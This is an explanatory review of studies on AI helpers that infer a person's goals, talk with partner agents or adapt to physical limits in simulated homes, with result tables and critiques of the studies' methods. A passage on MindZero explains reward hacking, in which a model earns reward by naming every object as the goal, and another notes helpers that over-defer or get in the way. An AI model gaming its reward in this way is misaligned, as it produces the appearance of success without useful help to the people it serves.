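The middle answer, which Bayes' rule gave, scores highest. Without the bonus, the model would score highest by assigning all the probability to one goal. For any list of different goals, the Bayesian probabilities earn the most reward, so the model can then increase its reward only by listing better goals.

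The listed goals have to be different. If the model listed "laying the table" twice at 50% each, and the scorer counted both, it would get −0.446, the best score so far, for presenting one goal as two uncertain ones. The prompt asks for diverse goals, which should discourage this.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues had the model write 32 answers to each prompt, then used a method called GRPO to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scorer is needed only for training. Afterwards, the model writes goals and their probabilities directly, and NOPA's planner decides how to help.

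O-WAH used another language model as the scorer, Qwen3-235B (2025), which has nearly 60 times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B (2025), one of the models being trained. The scorer therefore doesn't share a planner with Alice, unlike NOPA, although a planner still produced the recordings of her.

### Twenty recordings and a menu of goals

The O-WAH models trained on only 20 episodes (968 steps), compared with NOPA's 6,000 episodes. They had no goal labels but a good deal of other information about the goals. The prompt lists the five types of task and specifies that Alice takes everything to a single place. The required answer format allows only 11 kinds of object and five destinations. Helping someone who also carries towels to the bathroom would require at least a new prompt.

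The table gives the percentage speedups with a simulated Alice. The models listed ten possible goals at each step, and the larger ones ran without extended thinking.

| Source of the inferred goals | Released | Before MindZero training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random goal | – | −2.2 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2024 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 1.7 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 2.3 | 19.1 |
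| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 12.3 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 9.4 | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | December 2025 | 17.7 | – |

Two of the three small models improved greatly. Qwen3-4B outperformed the model that had scored its answers, using less than a fifth of the computation. Judging whether a goal explains an action may be easier than coming up with the right goal. If so, a model's scores can be used to train another model to infer goals better than the scorer does.

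The lead over Gemini-3-Flash is too small to mean much with 16 test episodes, and Gemini-3-Flash came out ahead in the study with people, covered in a later section. The test may also have been slightly easier than intended. According to the paper, training and testing used different apartments, but its appendix lists Apartment 3 for both.

Llama-3.2-3B could not produce a list of goals in the required format, so Zhang, Lu and colleagues first trained it on answers written by Llama-3.1-8B. They think it learned the poor quality of those answers along with their format. The same model did best of the three on MMToM-QA, the question-answering test described earlier, where it scored 77.8% after separate training. That test only required choosing between two answers, so the score was a poor predictor of how well the model would list goals for a helper.

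### What happens without each part of the reward

Zhang, Lu and colleagues also trained three reduced versions of the Qwen3-4B helper.

| Version | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Complete | 19.1% |
| Without the plausibility term | 17.0% |
| With one guess per step | 10.3% |
| Without the bonus for spreading its bets | 5.2% |

The plausibility term is meant to block a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. In this case, the model could name every object as part of the goal. The likelihood would be high because the guess would seem to explain whatever Alice picks up, but a helper with that goal couldn't tell which objects to leave alone.

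Suppose the scorer gives Alice's actions a likelihood of 0.9 under "move everything" and 0.64 under "lay the table". Likelihood alone would favor "move everything", which is a useless guess. If the scorer also gives the two goals priors of 0.001 and 0.5, the products are 0.0009 and 0.32, so "lay the table" scores much higher. The scorer also gives low priors to goals such as putting an apple in the dishwasher or laying a table with very different numbers of plates and forks.

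In principle, the likelihood already counts against "move everything", because someone who wants to move 20 objects could start with any of them, which makes each particular first move less likely. A language model's score may not account for this and may reflect only whether the action fits the goal.

Removing the term lowered performance by only 2.1 percentage points, so the hack can't have dominated that run completely. The list of tasks in the prompt probably helped to limit it. With only 16 episodes, the size of the drop is also uncertain.

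The other two results are harder to reconcile. A model that gives only one guess has to assign it 100%, so its bonus is always zero. The third version therefore had no effective bonus, like the fourth, yet it did twice as well as the fourth, which could list ten goals. One possible reason is that without the bonus the model puts nearly all its probability on one goal, so the other nine have almost no effect on the reward. They would get little training but could still end up in the list the planner uses.

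### Why the large models kept turning round

Zhang, Lu and colleagues also tested MindZero in a simpler setting, where the same large models did not help at all. This setting is a *grid world*, a board of 10 by 10 squares with eight coloured objects. The simulated person wants to put two particular objects next to each other, which gives 28 possible goals. The helper sees an image of the board and the person's path, and names two possible pairs at each step.

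GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash both had a speedup of 0.0%. Their guesses about the goal changed constantly, so the helper kept changing direction and picked nothing up before the task ended. After MindZero training, two small vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B (both 2025), reached speedups of 23.0% and 24.5%.

A helper's guesses about the goal need to be both accurate and stable. Suppose Alice needs a plate and a fork, which lie six steps from the helper in opposite directions. A helper that switches between them at every step is always heading for something she wants, but it never reaches either one. If it kept heading for one of them, it would get there in six steps. Measuring accuracy one step at a time can't reveal this failure, but counting how often the helper changes its target would. Sticking to a wrong guess is no better than switching, as the WAH helper with a random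 goal showed.

The grid-world results don't isolate the effect of instability, because the large models' guesses were also inaccurate until near the end. On separate two-choice questions about the same grid world, GPT-5.2 got 50.7% right, about the same as guessing, so it may not have understood the image well enough to make stable guesses. Gemini-3-Flash answered 68.0% correctly but still gave no speedup.

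The trained models' prompt also included the information that the person always goes to the nearer object first, which the untrained models' prompt lacked. Some of the gap between them could come from that hint.

In O-WAH, where Gemini-3-Flash reached 17.7%, several differences may have made the helper steadier. The models read text instead of an image and could list ten goals instead of two. *Sequential Monte Carlo* carried the guesses from one step to the next and adjusted their weights as Alice acted. NOPA's planner also tends to finish what it has started. Zhang, Lu and colleagues did not test these differences separately, but a designer could add the last two to any language model without retraining it.

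### The cost of AutoToM

AutoToM, which builds a new Bayesian model for each question, would be a natural method to compare with MindZero. Zhang, Jin and colleagues write in the abstract of their NeurIPS 2025 version that it can support online inference for agents that act in an environment, and MindZero takes its use of sequential Monte Carlo from it. But Zhang, Lu and colleagues left AutoToM out of their O-WAH comparison because it was too slow for real-time use.

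On MMToM-QA with Qwen3-4B, AutoToM scored 54.7% and MindZero 72.7%, and AutoToM used about 14 times as much computation. However, MindZero had trained on 4,866 examples made from the benchmark's training set, while AutoToM needs no training. With Gemini-3-Flash, AutoToM scored 80.2%, higher than any of the MindZero models. MindZero's advantage is therefore that a small model can do well on the kind of task it was trained on and stay fast.

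Speed was also the reason for running the large models without extended thinking. This is sensible for a robot helping someone in real time, but O-WAH counts steps and doesn't penalize slow thinking. On MMToM-QA, extended thinking raised GPT-5.2's score from 65.0% to 73.5% and left Qwen3-235B's almost unchanged. With extended thinking, GPT-5.2 might well have done better than 9.4% in O-WAH. A table comparing AutoToM with the thinking models, including their delays in seconds, would have been useful.

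### Newer models and the decision to step in

No one seems to have published O-WAH speedups for the much stronger models released since GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, so the scores above are weak evidence of what a current model could do. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests two slightly newer models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from early 2026, on a related problem. It uses VirtualHome and ThreeDWorld to test whether a robot can go from watching someone to helping at the right moment.

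In one scenario, David wants an apple but is wrong about where it is. The robot should do nothing until his mistake stops him from finding the apple, then take it out of the fridge and give it to him. In other scenarios nobody needs help, and the robot should stay out of the way throughout.

| System | Stepped in at the right time, when needed | Stayed out of the way, when not needed | Completed the task |
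|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.59% | 99.51% | 3.80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.00% | 86.61% | 2.25% |
| MindClaw | 35.71% | 99.90% | 14.36% |

Zhang, Wan and colleagues built MindClaw for the test. Their abstract gives 36.63% for its timely help, but only 35.71% is consistent with the average they report. A robot that never moves would score 100% in the middle column, so high scores there are easy to misread. One open video model never moved and averaged 50% across the first two columns.

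These results don't contradict Gemini-3-Flash's useful speedup in O-WAH, because the language model had a different job in each test. In O-WAH it only had to list goals, and NOPA's planner decided whether to act, what to fetch and how to get there. In MindHelper, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to make all those decisions themselves from a continuous stream of observations, so a low score could come from a poor inference, excessive caution or a badly written action.

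At each step, MindClaw decides whether to update its memory, reason about the person, prepare an action or do nothing. Its memory is a table that records where each object is and, separately, where each person believes it is. The WAH planner keeps no such record of what Alice believes. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues removed the table from MindClaw, the share of completed tasks fell from 14.36% to zero.

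## Cooperating by message with language-model agents

None of the helpers described so far could ask Alice a question. NOPA has to infer from her movements which table she is laying, and a WAH helper that moves her apple can't tell her where the apple is now. Communicative Watch-And-Help (C-WAH) and ThreeDWorld Multi-Agent Transport (TDW-MAT) let agents write to each other in ordinary language. Both agents know the goal from the start, so their messages are about where things are and who will fetch them. In the first experiments, these messages barely changed how fast two artificial agents worked.

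### Two tests in which talking takes time

Zhang and colleagues based C-WAH on the original activities, but replaced reading a book with preparing afternoon tea, so every goal consists of putting objects in place. The ten test episodes include two for each of the five activities. An episode has three to five subgoals, one per object, and a limit of 250 steps. A message can have up to 500 characters and takes one step, which the sender could have used to walk or search.

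TDW-MAT has 24 test episodes, each with ten targets and two to five containers. Sending a message seems to take up much less of an episode there than in C-WAH. In an example log from Zhang and colleagues, an agent sends a message at frame 584 and starts its next action at frame 585. That is one frame out of 3,000, whereas a step in C-WAH is about a sixtieth of a typical episode for a good pair of agents.

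### One decision by CoELA

CoELA, the agent Zhang and colleagues built for these tests, uses GPT-4 to write messages and choose actions. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob have to put wine, juice, an apple, a pancake and a pound cake on the kitchen table.

1. **Perceive.** Alice is in the kitchen. She sees an apple, nine containers she hasn't checked, and Bob, who is holding another apple.
2. **Update memory.** A program adds this to her record of the home, the progress so far, Bob's last known state, and recent actions and messages. The record shows that she hasn't explored the living room or the bedroom.
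3. **Draft a message.** GPT-4 receives the record as text and writes a message asking Bob to put down his apple and check the bedroom while Alice searches the kitchen.
4. **Choose.** A program lists the 14 things Alice could do next. She could send the draft, explore one of two rooms, check one of ten containers or grab the apple. GPT-4 reasons through the options and picks a kitchen cabinet, so Bob never receives the message.
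5. **Execute.** An ordinary program takes Alice to the cabinet and opens it.

Drafting a message uses computing time at every decision, but it takes a step only if the agent sends it.

This design worked well in 2023. As the earlier tables showed, two CoELA agents took 57 steps on C-WAH with symbolic input, compared with 75 for two planners, and they also beat two rule-based agents on TDW-MAT.

Zhang and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of CoELA. Without memory, the agents needed nearly twice as many steps. When GPT-4 had to choose every small movement, they struggled to finish any task. With GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, they made more reasoning errors and sent more useless messages. Removing messages between artificial agents did not significantly reduce performance, but messages mattered more when the partner was a person, as a later section describes.

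### Why the messages added so little

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of using messages well, which requires an agent to judge what its partner already knows and is about to do. The language models of the time could not do this reliably. In one episode, Alice sees Bob with a container in one hand and a target object in the other. She concludes that he doesn't know how to use containers and sends him instructions, but he is already putting the object in. CoELA reasons only about complete actions, so it can't tell that Bob is halfway through one.

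The agents also have little to discuss, because both know the goal and each can see what the other is holding when they are in the same room. They have at most five objects to find, so if they happen to search different rooms, they probably lose little by not having agreed on it beforehand.

The result for a team of one planner and one CoELA agent supports this explanation. The planner apparently could not read free-form messages, yet the pair took 59 steps, compared with 57 for two CoELA agents that could talk to each other. Most of CoELA's advantage over a second planner must therefore have come from how it chose its actions.

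Some conversations were useful. In one, Bob proposes to search the kitchen while Alice checks the other rooms. She replies that she is already in the kitchen and suggests a better division, which he accepts. Zhang and colleagues never saw CoELA agents argue, and they suggest that this is because language models learn to follow instructions and trust their partners. Such trust saves time when the partner is sensible, but it would be a weakness if the partner were mistaken.

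### Agreeing on a longer plan

CoELA agents decide on one action at a time, so two agents may each pick up the nearest object and carry it to the bed when it would be faster for one of them to fill a basket. In *CaPo* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), the agents agree on a plan first. A randomly chosen agent drafts a plan that divides up the whole task. Its partner comments on the draft, and they revise it for up to three rounds. They discuss the plan again whenever one of them finds a target or completes a subtask.

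CaPo delivered 84% of the targets on TDW-MAT and CoELA delivered 72%, both with GPT-3.5 and true object labels. Liu and colleagues tested how much each part of the planning contributed.

| Version of CaPo | Targets delivered |
|---|---|
| No shared plan | 73% |
| One agent's first draft, never changed | 74% |
| A plan that both agents discussed, never changed | 77% |
| A discussed plan that they revise as they make progress | 84% |

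The initial discussion added three percentage points, and the later revisions added seven. This makes sense because the agents start out knowing almost nothing about where the targets are, so they have little to divide up in an early plan.

With GPT-4, CaPo took 51 steps on C-WAH, compared with 57 for CoELA. But Liu and colleagues copied the CoELA figure from the 2023 paper, so part of the difference could come from changes to GPT-4 in the meantime.

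ELHPlan also makes longer plans, but without discussion between the agents. A central planner has access to everything that either agent has seen and gives each one an *action chain*, a short list of actions with a stated purpose. For example, to put two plates on the kitchen table, an agent grabs plate 368, grabs plate 370 and carries both to the table. If an agent is about to enter an unexplored room, the planner writes "replan" as the next item and fills in the details later. Before each action, a program checks that it is still possible and that the other agent isn't trying to get the same object.

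Ling and colleagues designed ELHPlan to save tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. With GPT-4o, it used about 22,000 tokens per C-WAH task, compared with about 73,000 for REVECA. Without action chains, ELHPlan needed 63% more steps. ELHPlan's agents also walked 109 metres, compared with 86 for REVECA's, and the extra distance would matter more with a real robot than it does in a step count.

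ELHPlan solves an easier problem because its agents share their observations without using a step. In C-WAH as Zhang and colleagues designed it, Bob learns what Alice found in the bedroom only if she uses a step to tell him or he goes to look. Even with this advantage, ELHPlan took more steps than REVECA, so knowing everything the partner has seen isn't enough to make a pair fast.

### Asking only when the answer matters

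A more direct way to limit talking is to send a message only when it is likely to change what someone does. *REVECA* (Seo, Noh and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to deal with outdated information. Suppose Alice saw an apple in the living room 20 steps ago and now plans to fetch it. REVECA has a language model reconstruct where Bob has probably been since then. If he is unlikely to have touched the apple, Alice goes to get it. Otherwise she asks him, and makes a new plan if he says he has taken it.

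REVECA also rates how relevant each object is to the goal and gives the model information about whether Alice or Bob is closer to it. It describes the distances in words, such as "I'm closer than Bob", because Seo and colleagues found this worked better than numbers. With GPT-4o mini, the complete system took 44.2 steps on C-WAH. Removing the check for outdated plans increased this to 45.8, and removing the information about who was closer increased it to 71.6.

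The second result suggests that conversation was not CoELA's main weakness. Zhang and colleagues had listed its lack of spatial information as a limitation, because the model chose among rooms and objects without knowing how far away they were. Two agents that know the distances can often divide the work sensibly without exchanging messages.

The relevance ratings mattered mainly in a cluttered home. Without the ratings, the average rose by only two steps in ordinary C-WAH, but it rose from 53.4 to 82.1 steps when Seo and colleagues added 20 objects unrelated to the task. Ordinary C-WAH probably makes it too easy to ignore irrelevant objects.

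*Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced CoBel-World, a system in which each agent keeps an explicit record of its own beliefs and its partner's. If Alice sees Bob holding a banana, the system records "Alice believes Bob holds banana". If Bob writes that he found an apple in the bedroom, it records "Alice believes Bob believes apple in bedroom". A language model uses these records to predict what each agent will do next. Alice sends a message if the predictions conflict, for example because both agents are about to search the same room, or if one agent lacks information the other has.

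A helper with such a record could prevent the false beliefs that caused wasted trips in the original test. When Wang and colleagues removed the part that updates and predicts beliefs, the average number of steps on C-WAH rose from 52 to 68. When they kept that part but wrote the beliefs as ordinary text, it rose only to 55.

On C-WAH with GPT-4o, CoBel-World used 314 tokens per episode for messages, compared with 993 for CoELA and 11,324 for CaPo. These figures leave out the tokens CoBel-World uses to reason about beliefs, so they don't show that it is cheaper to run.

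PCE, the system in *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026), compares the value of a message directly with the value of acting. Its name stands for Planner, Composer and Evaluator. The planner is a language model that reasons about what to do, and in doing so makes guesses, such as "the food might be in the living room". The composer arranges these guesses in a tree, with a branch for each being true or false and an action at the end of every path. The evaluator then gives each path the score

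U = L × G − λC.

L is the probability that the guesses on the path are right, G is how much the action would help if they are, C is the cost of the action, and λ sets how much cost matters. The cost of a walk depends on its distance, and the cost of a message depends on its length.

Suppose Alice needs a cupcake and λ is 1. She could explore the living room or ask Bob whether he has seen one elsewhere.

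| Option | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Explore the living room | 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.3 | 0.10 |
| Ask Bob, who has just arrived | 0.2 × 0.7 − 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Ask Bob, who has searched the kitchen | 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.1 | 0.18 |

Alice explores if Bob has only just arrived, but asks if he has had time to find something.

The formula has two faults. It penalizes longer messages, although a C-WAH message takes one step whatever its length. It also scores each path separately, so a question that would be useful under several guesses gets credit for only one of them. This could make PCE send too few messages.

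A language model estimates the probabilities and gains. Four experts scored the same cases on a scale from 1 to 5, and their scores differed from the model's by about a point on average. The paper calls this strong alignment, but the model's estimates may be fairly rough, because a program that always answered 3 would be off by only 1.2 points if the experts' scores were spread evenly over the scale.

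PCE took 42.8 steps on C-WAH with GPT-4o mini. PCE and REVECA also ran with different rules about when to talk, and these runs give the best available measure of how much messages help in this test.

| System | When the agents send messages | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| PCE | When a message scores higher than acting (1.7 messages per episode) | 42.8 |
| PCE | Never | 45.4 |
| PCE | Before acting, for as long as they can learn more (4.8 messages) | 46.7 |
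| REVECA | Mainly to start, to check a doubtful plan and to report a finished subgoal | 44.2 |
| REVECA | Before every action, to share everything they have seen | 45.5 |

Well-chosen messages saved PCE 2.6 steps, or about 6%, compared with silence. Talking too much cost slightly more than that.

The tree of guesses also accounts for less than a quarter of PCE's lead over CoELA. On the same model, CoELA took 60.4 steps, while PCE's planner alone, without the composer and evaluator, took 46.7. The planner, which also gives the model each agent's distance from each object, accounts for the rest of the lead.

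### Learning when to talk

Most of these systems improve the instructions around a language model without changing the model itself. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues instead fine-tuned an open model, Llama 2, on 572 good examples of CoELA running on GPT-4. On TDW-MAT with images, this raised the transport rate from 0.53 to 0.70, almost equal to GPT-4's. But it required a stronger model to generate the examples and people to select them.

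Zhou, Gan and Cherian (2026), in *LLawCo*, trained models on their own experience instead. The process has four stages:

1. The agents attempt a set of training tasks. The model reads the record of each failure and writes down what went wrong. In one case, an agent kept asking its partner to put objects on the table but never picked any up itself.
2. The model condenses these reasons into at most five "laws", such as "Minimize Redundancy".
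3. From the successful episodes, it selects those that follow the laws and writes a reason for each action that refers to one of them.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on these reasons and actions.

With all four models tested on TDW-MAT, the trained agents beat both CoELA and RoCo, an agent that talks only before the task starts. Trained Qwen-3-14B agents reached 0.80, compared with 0.73 for the same model running CoELA. The trained agents led the better of the two competitors by an average of almost six percentage points. The paper reports a lead of 6.8 points, which matches the lead over CoELA alone.

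Zhou and colleagues also added messages to PARTNR, the large benchmark described earlier, which consists of household tasks for a robot and a person. Their version, PARTNR-Dialog, lets researchers compare a simple agent called ReAct, which can't talk, with one that differs mainly in that it can. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent and its partner completed.

| Model | Silent agent | Same kind of agent with messages | LLawCo |
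|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Being able to send messages clearly helped only one of the four models and made the smallest one much worse. Even after training, the smallest model did better with an agent that couldn't send messages. Messages seem to help only models that are good enough to use them, which fits what Zhang and colleagues found when they replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5.

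The laws strongly affect how much an agent talks. In 100 test situations from TDW-MAT, a model without laws chose to send a message in 55% of them, and LLawCo did so in 92%. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the law "Begin with a Plan" with "Prioritize Immediate Action", the share fell to 19%. Changing the laws would therefore make it easy to adapt a helper to someone who dislikes being interrupted. The researchers caution that laws learned from successful episodes could still include undesirable habits, so a person would need to check them.

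### Separating the method from the model

Each new system used different language models, so it is hard to tell from the headline scores which method is best. Two of the papers compare several systems using the same models. The table shows each system's average steps on C-WAH with symbolic input in those comparisons.

| Model | CoELA | CaPo | REVECA | CoBel-World | PCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
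| GPT-4o mini | 60.4 | 60.8 | 46.8 | – | 42.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.7 | 68.3 | 53.9 | – | 49.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 77.2 | 75.9 | 62.6 | – | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 59.9 | – | 52.3 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.2 | 59.1 | – | 55.7 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.3 | 72.8 | – | 65.1 | – |

CoELA's average varies by 17 steps depending on the language model, as much as the gap between CoELA and PCE on GPT-4o mini. But REVECA, CoBel-World and PCE beat CoELA on every model the papers used to compare them, so their gains don't come only from better models. CaPo's six-step lead over CoELA in its own paper mostly disappears.

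The results on TDW-MAT are harder to reconcile. In *From Assumptions to Actions*, the share of targets delivered was at least ten percentage points higher for CaPo than for CoELA with each of the three models tested. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, CaPo delivered fewer targets than CoELA with each of their three models. The two papers have no models in common, so the ranking may depend on the model, but it could also depend on how each team set up the systems.

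Even the same system on the same model can get very different scores in different papers. CoELA with GPT-4o mini delivered 53% of the targets in the REVECA paper, 62.5% in the PCE paper and 77.5% in the ELHPlan paper. REVECA with GPT-4o mini took 44.2 steps on C-WAH in its own paper, but 55.3 when Ling and colleagues ran it, even though they stopped episodes at 150 steps. The pair of planners, which uses no language model, also varied, taking 75 steps in 2023 and between 65 and 69 in three later papers.

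Different inputs may explain some of REVECA's lead over CoELA. Seo and colleagues compare REVECA's transport rate of 0.87 with the 0.71 that CoELA achieved with GPT-4 using images. But two rule-based agents scored 0.79 in Seo and colleagues' tests, close to the 0.75 that Zhang and colleagues measured with true labels and well above the 0.61 they measured with images. If REVECA also had true labels, it should be compared with CoELA's 0.85, which would leave only a small lead.

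None of these papers tests the much stronger models released later in 2026. Those models might depend less on the surrounding system, or might finally be able to send only the messages worth sending.

### Ten episodes for both tuning and testing

One bad run can change a C-WAH average a lot because there are only ten test episodes. If a pair that usually takes 50 steps gets stuck once and runs to the 250-step limit, its average rises by 20 steps. Wang and colleagues ran every system three times and report standard deviations of one to three steps for most averages. The results are therefore fairly repeatable on these ten tasks, but a different system might do best on ten others.

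C-WAH also has no separate training tasks, so researchers who adjust their systems within the benchmark must do so on the test tasks. PCE's results are very sensitive to such adjustments. It took 42.8 steps with its default memory of the last three messages, but 49.5 with two messages and 49.7 with four. There is no obvious reason why three should be so much better. The difference is larger than PCE's four-step lead over REVECA, and since these tests also used C-WAH, the default settings may partly reflect peculiarities of its ten episodes.

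Zhou and colleagues left C-WAH out of their experiments because their method needs training data. TDW-MAT is somewhat better in this respect, with 24 episodes for training and 24 for testing. The need for training data was also part of the reason they built PARTNR-Dialog, which has 2,000 training episodes and 1,000 for validation.

### Messages when the goal is hidden

C-WAH and TDW-MAT also leave out the situation in which a message could help most, where the helper doesn't know the goal. In the earlier example, Alice needs 100 steps to lay a table alone, and a helper that knows the goal halves the remaining steps. If the helper asks what she is doing at step 1 and she answers at step 2, they finish at about step 52, a speedup of 0.92. A helper that had to watch her until step 40 achieved a speedup of only 0.43. A single question could therefore help far more than all the messages in a C-WAH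 episode, as long as Alice is willing to answer and her answer is clear.

People often leave details out of what they say because they expect the listener to fill them in. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) introduces CLIPS, a helper that infers a person's goal from what they do and say. CLIPS extends inverse planning with a language model that estimates how likely a person with a given plan is to give a particular instruction. Suppose Alice has put out three plates and says, "Could you get the glasses?" She doesn't say how many she wants, but the plates make three the most likely number.

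*GOMA* (Ying, Jha and colleagues, 2024) addresses what the helper should say. Its method looks for differences between the two agents' beliefs and chooses messages that would correct those that matter for the goal. If the helper has moved an apple that Alice is about to look for, it should tell her where the apple is. It should say nothing if she no longer needs apples, even though her belief about the apple's location is still wrong.

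A version of C-WAH that gave the goal only to Alice would test both skills. It would need few changes, since the agents can already send messages and the planner that plays Alice already works from a list of goal predicates. The main addition would be a way for her to answer questions, including vague ones.

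## Helping a partner with physical limits

The right help can depend on what a person can't do as well as on what they want. A child who wants an apple from the top of the fridge needs someone to reach it, while a wheelchair user may only need someone to move a chair out of the doorway. In Constrained Human-AI Cooperation (CHAIC), the helper has to infer the person's goal and physical limits from its own camera images. The best helper tested in 2024 increased the share of objects delivered in every task, but it often carried objects the person didn't want.

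### Four partners and eight tasks

Du and colleagues gave every partner a range of heights they can reach and a maximum weight they can lift. The child can reach up to 1.5 metres. The wheelchair user can reach from 0.25 to 1.5 metres and cannot get past furniture that blocks the way. The person with a bicycle moves slowly, has to park it before picking anything up, and is with a child who sometimes runs away. The frail person has a strength of 100, compared with the helper's 600.

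| Task | Partner | What is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | Adult without limits | Only the hidden goal |
| High target | Child | The objects are on cabinets or fridges, and some are fragile |
| High container | Child | The containers are out of reach |
| High goal location | Child | The destination is out of reach |
| Low target | Wheelchair user | The objects are on the ground |
| Obstacle | Wheelchair user | Furniture blocks the way between most rooms |
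| Shopping | Person with a bicycle | The goods are spread over six shops, and the child may run away |
| Moving house | Frail person | Five pieces of furniture have to go onto a truck |

Each task has 12 training episodes and 12 test episodes. In the indoor tasks, the partner wants everything of one type, such as food, and one object of another type, about ten objects in total. A helper that correctly infers "food" will therefore still miss the object of the other type unless it sees the partner go for it.

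The partner follows hand-written rules and can identify every visible object. They explore until they find something useful. If they have no container and more than half the time is left, they look for a container first; otherwise they pick up the nearest target. When they can't carry any more, they go to the destination. With less than a quarter of the time left, they deliver whatever they are holding.

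As Du and colleagues describe them, these rules don't account for height or weight, so the child may keep reaching for the nearest orange even if it is too high. A real child would probably fetch a stool or ask an adult. The simulated child's repeated attempts make its limits easier to infer.

### When an action beyond the limit succeeds

An attempt beyond the partner's limits can still succeed, with probability

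exp(−δ/α) / β,

where δ is the amount by which the action exceeds the limit, and α and β are constants. A larger α makes the probability fall more slowly as the excess grows, and β reduces it for every attempt beyond the limit. If an object is both too high and too heavy, the simulator multiplies the two probabilities.

The paper gives no values for the constants, so the table uses assumed values of 200 for α and 2 for β. It applies the formula to the frail partner, who can lift 100. The furniture in the benchmark weighs between 50 and 900.

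| Weight | Excess (δ) | Chance of lifting it | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 150 | 50 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 300 | 200 | 18% | 5.4 |
| 800 | 700 | 1.5% | 66 |

A single failed attempt shows that the partner has a limit, since actions within the limits always work, but it doesn't show how far the action exceeded that limit. A success is weaker evidence because actions beyond the limits sometimes work too. If the partner happens to lift the 300-unit sofa on the first attempt, the helper may conclude that they can lift the next one alone.

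### Recognizing a failed attempt

The best helper extends CoELA, the language-model agent from the previous section, with a module that watches the partner. It works as follows.

1. A neural network finds and labels the objects in the camera image.
2. A second network classifies short video clips of the partner into six types: a successful or failed attempt to pick something up, a successful or failed attempt to put something on a surface, putting something in a container, and moving.
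3. A program assumes that the action involves the object nearest to the partner.
4. GPT-4 receives the result as text, along with the positions of known objects, and chooses from a list of plans, such as fetching a particular apple or following the partner.

In an example from *Human-AI Cooperation* (2024), conference slides by Du, Lyu and colleagues, a girl reaches for an orange. The second network gives a 93% probability that she is trying to pick something up and a 95% probability that she has failed. GPT-4 infers that she wants fruit and decides to pick up the orange for her.

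The network correctly classified 86% of the clips in a validation set, but those clips were easier than what a working helper sees. They came from an observer that only followed the partner, and Du and colleagues discarded any clip in which less than 20% of the partner was visible. A helper that is also fetching objects often sees its partner from far away or with furniture in the way.

The instructions to GPT-4 also include some of what it is supposed to infer. In the shopping task, they state that the partner moves slowly and needs both hands to move the bicycle, and advise the helper to pick up the same kind of item as the partner.

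### More deliveries, mostly of the wrong objects

Du and colleagues ran the main experiments in May and June 2024. The table gives the transport rates. "Vision" is a helper in which GPT-4o processes the last ten camera images directly, and "Action recognition" is the helper described above.

| Task | No helper | Random | Rule-based | Vision | Action recognition | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
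| No constraint | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| High target | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| High container | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| High goal location | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Low target | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Obstacle | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Shopping | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
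| Moving house | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

The action-recognition helper scored highest among the non-oracle helpers in six of the eight tasks, but its average over all eight was only slightly above the rule-based helper's (0.53 versus 0.50). The standard errors for single tasks are between 0.02 and 0.05, so the difference could be due to chance. The rule-based helper follows much the same rules as the partner and picks its targets at random from the available objects, without trying to infer the goal.

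With an unconstrained partner, 25% of the objects that the action-recognition helper delivered were ones the partner wanted, compared with 24% for the random helper and 88% for the oracle. In this task, the action-recognition helper seems to have learned almost nothing about the goal from watching the partner.

The helper still raised the transport rate because unwanted deliveries took time but had no other penalty. The pair delivered about 6.5 of ten targets, and the helper carried 22% of those, or roughly 1.4. If those were a quarter of everything the helper delivered, it also brought about four objects that someone would have to put back.

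Shopping was the exception, as 74% of its deliveries were wanted. Each shop sells only one category of goods, and GPT-4 had instructions to look for things of the same kind.

The moving-house task hardly tests inference, because all the furniture goes onto the truck. Even a random helper almost tripled the transport rate, simply because it was six times as strong as its partner.

The oracle knows the goal, the true label of every object and how much of the task is complete, so its lead comes from both better knowledge of the goal and more accurate object recognition. That lead doesn't measure how much misjudging the partner's limits hurts performance.

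### Following too closely, and leaving the path blocked

The vision helper often failed to work out what the partner wanted, even after seeing them pick something up. When this happened, it kept following them, delivered nothing, and sometimes blocked their path. In the task with a high destination, the child and the vision helper delivered 26% of the targets, compared with 28% for the child alone and 33% for the child with a random helper. The standard errors are about 5 percentage points, so the scores alone don't establish that the vision helper did harm. Du and colleagues' observation that it got in the way is better evidence.

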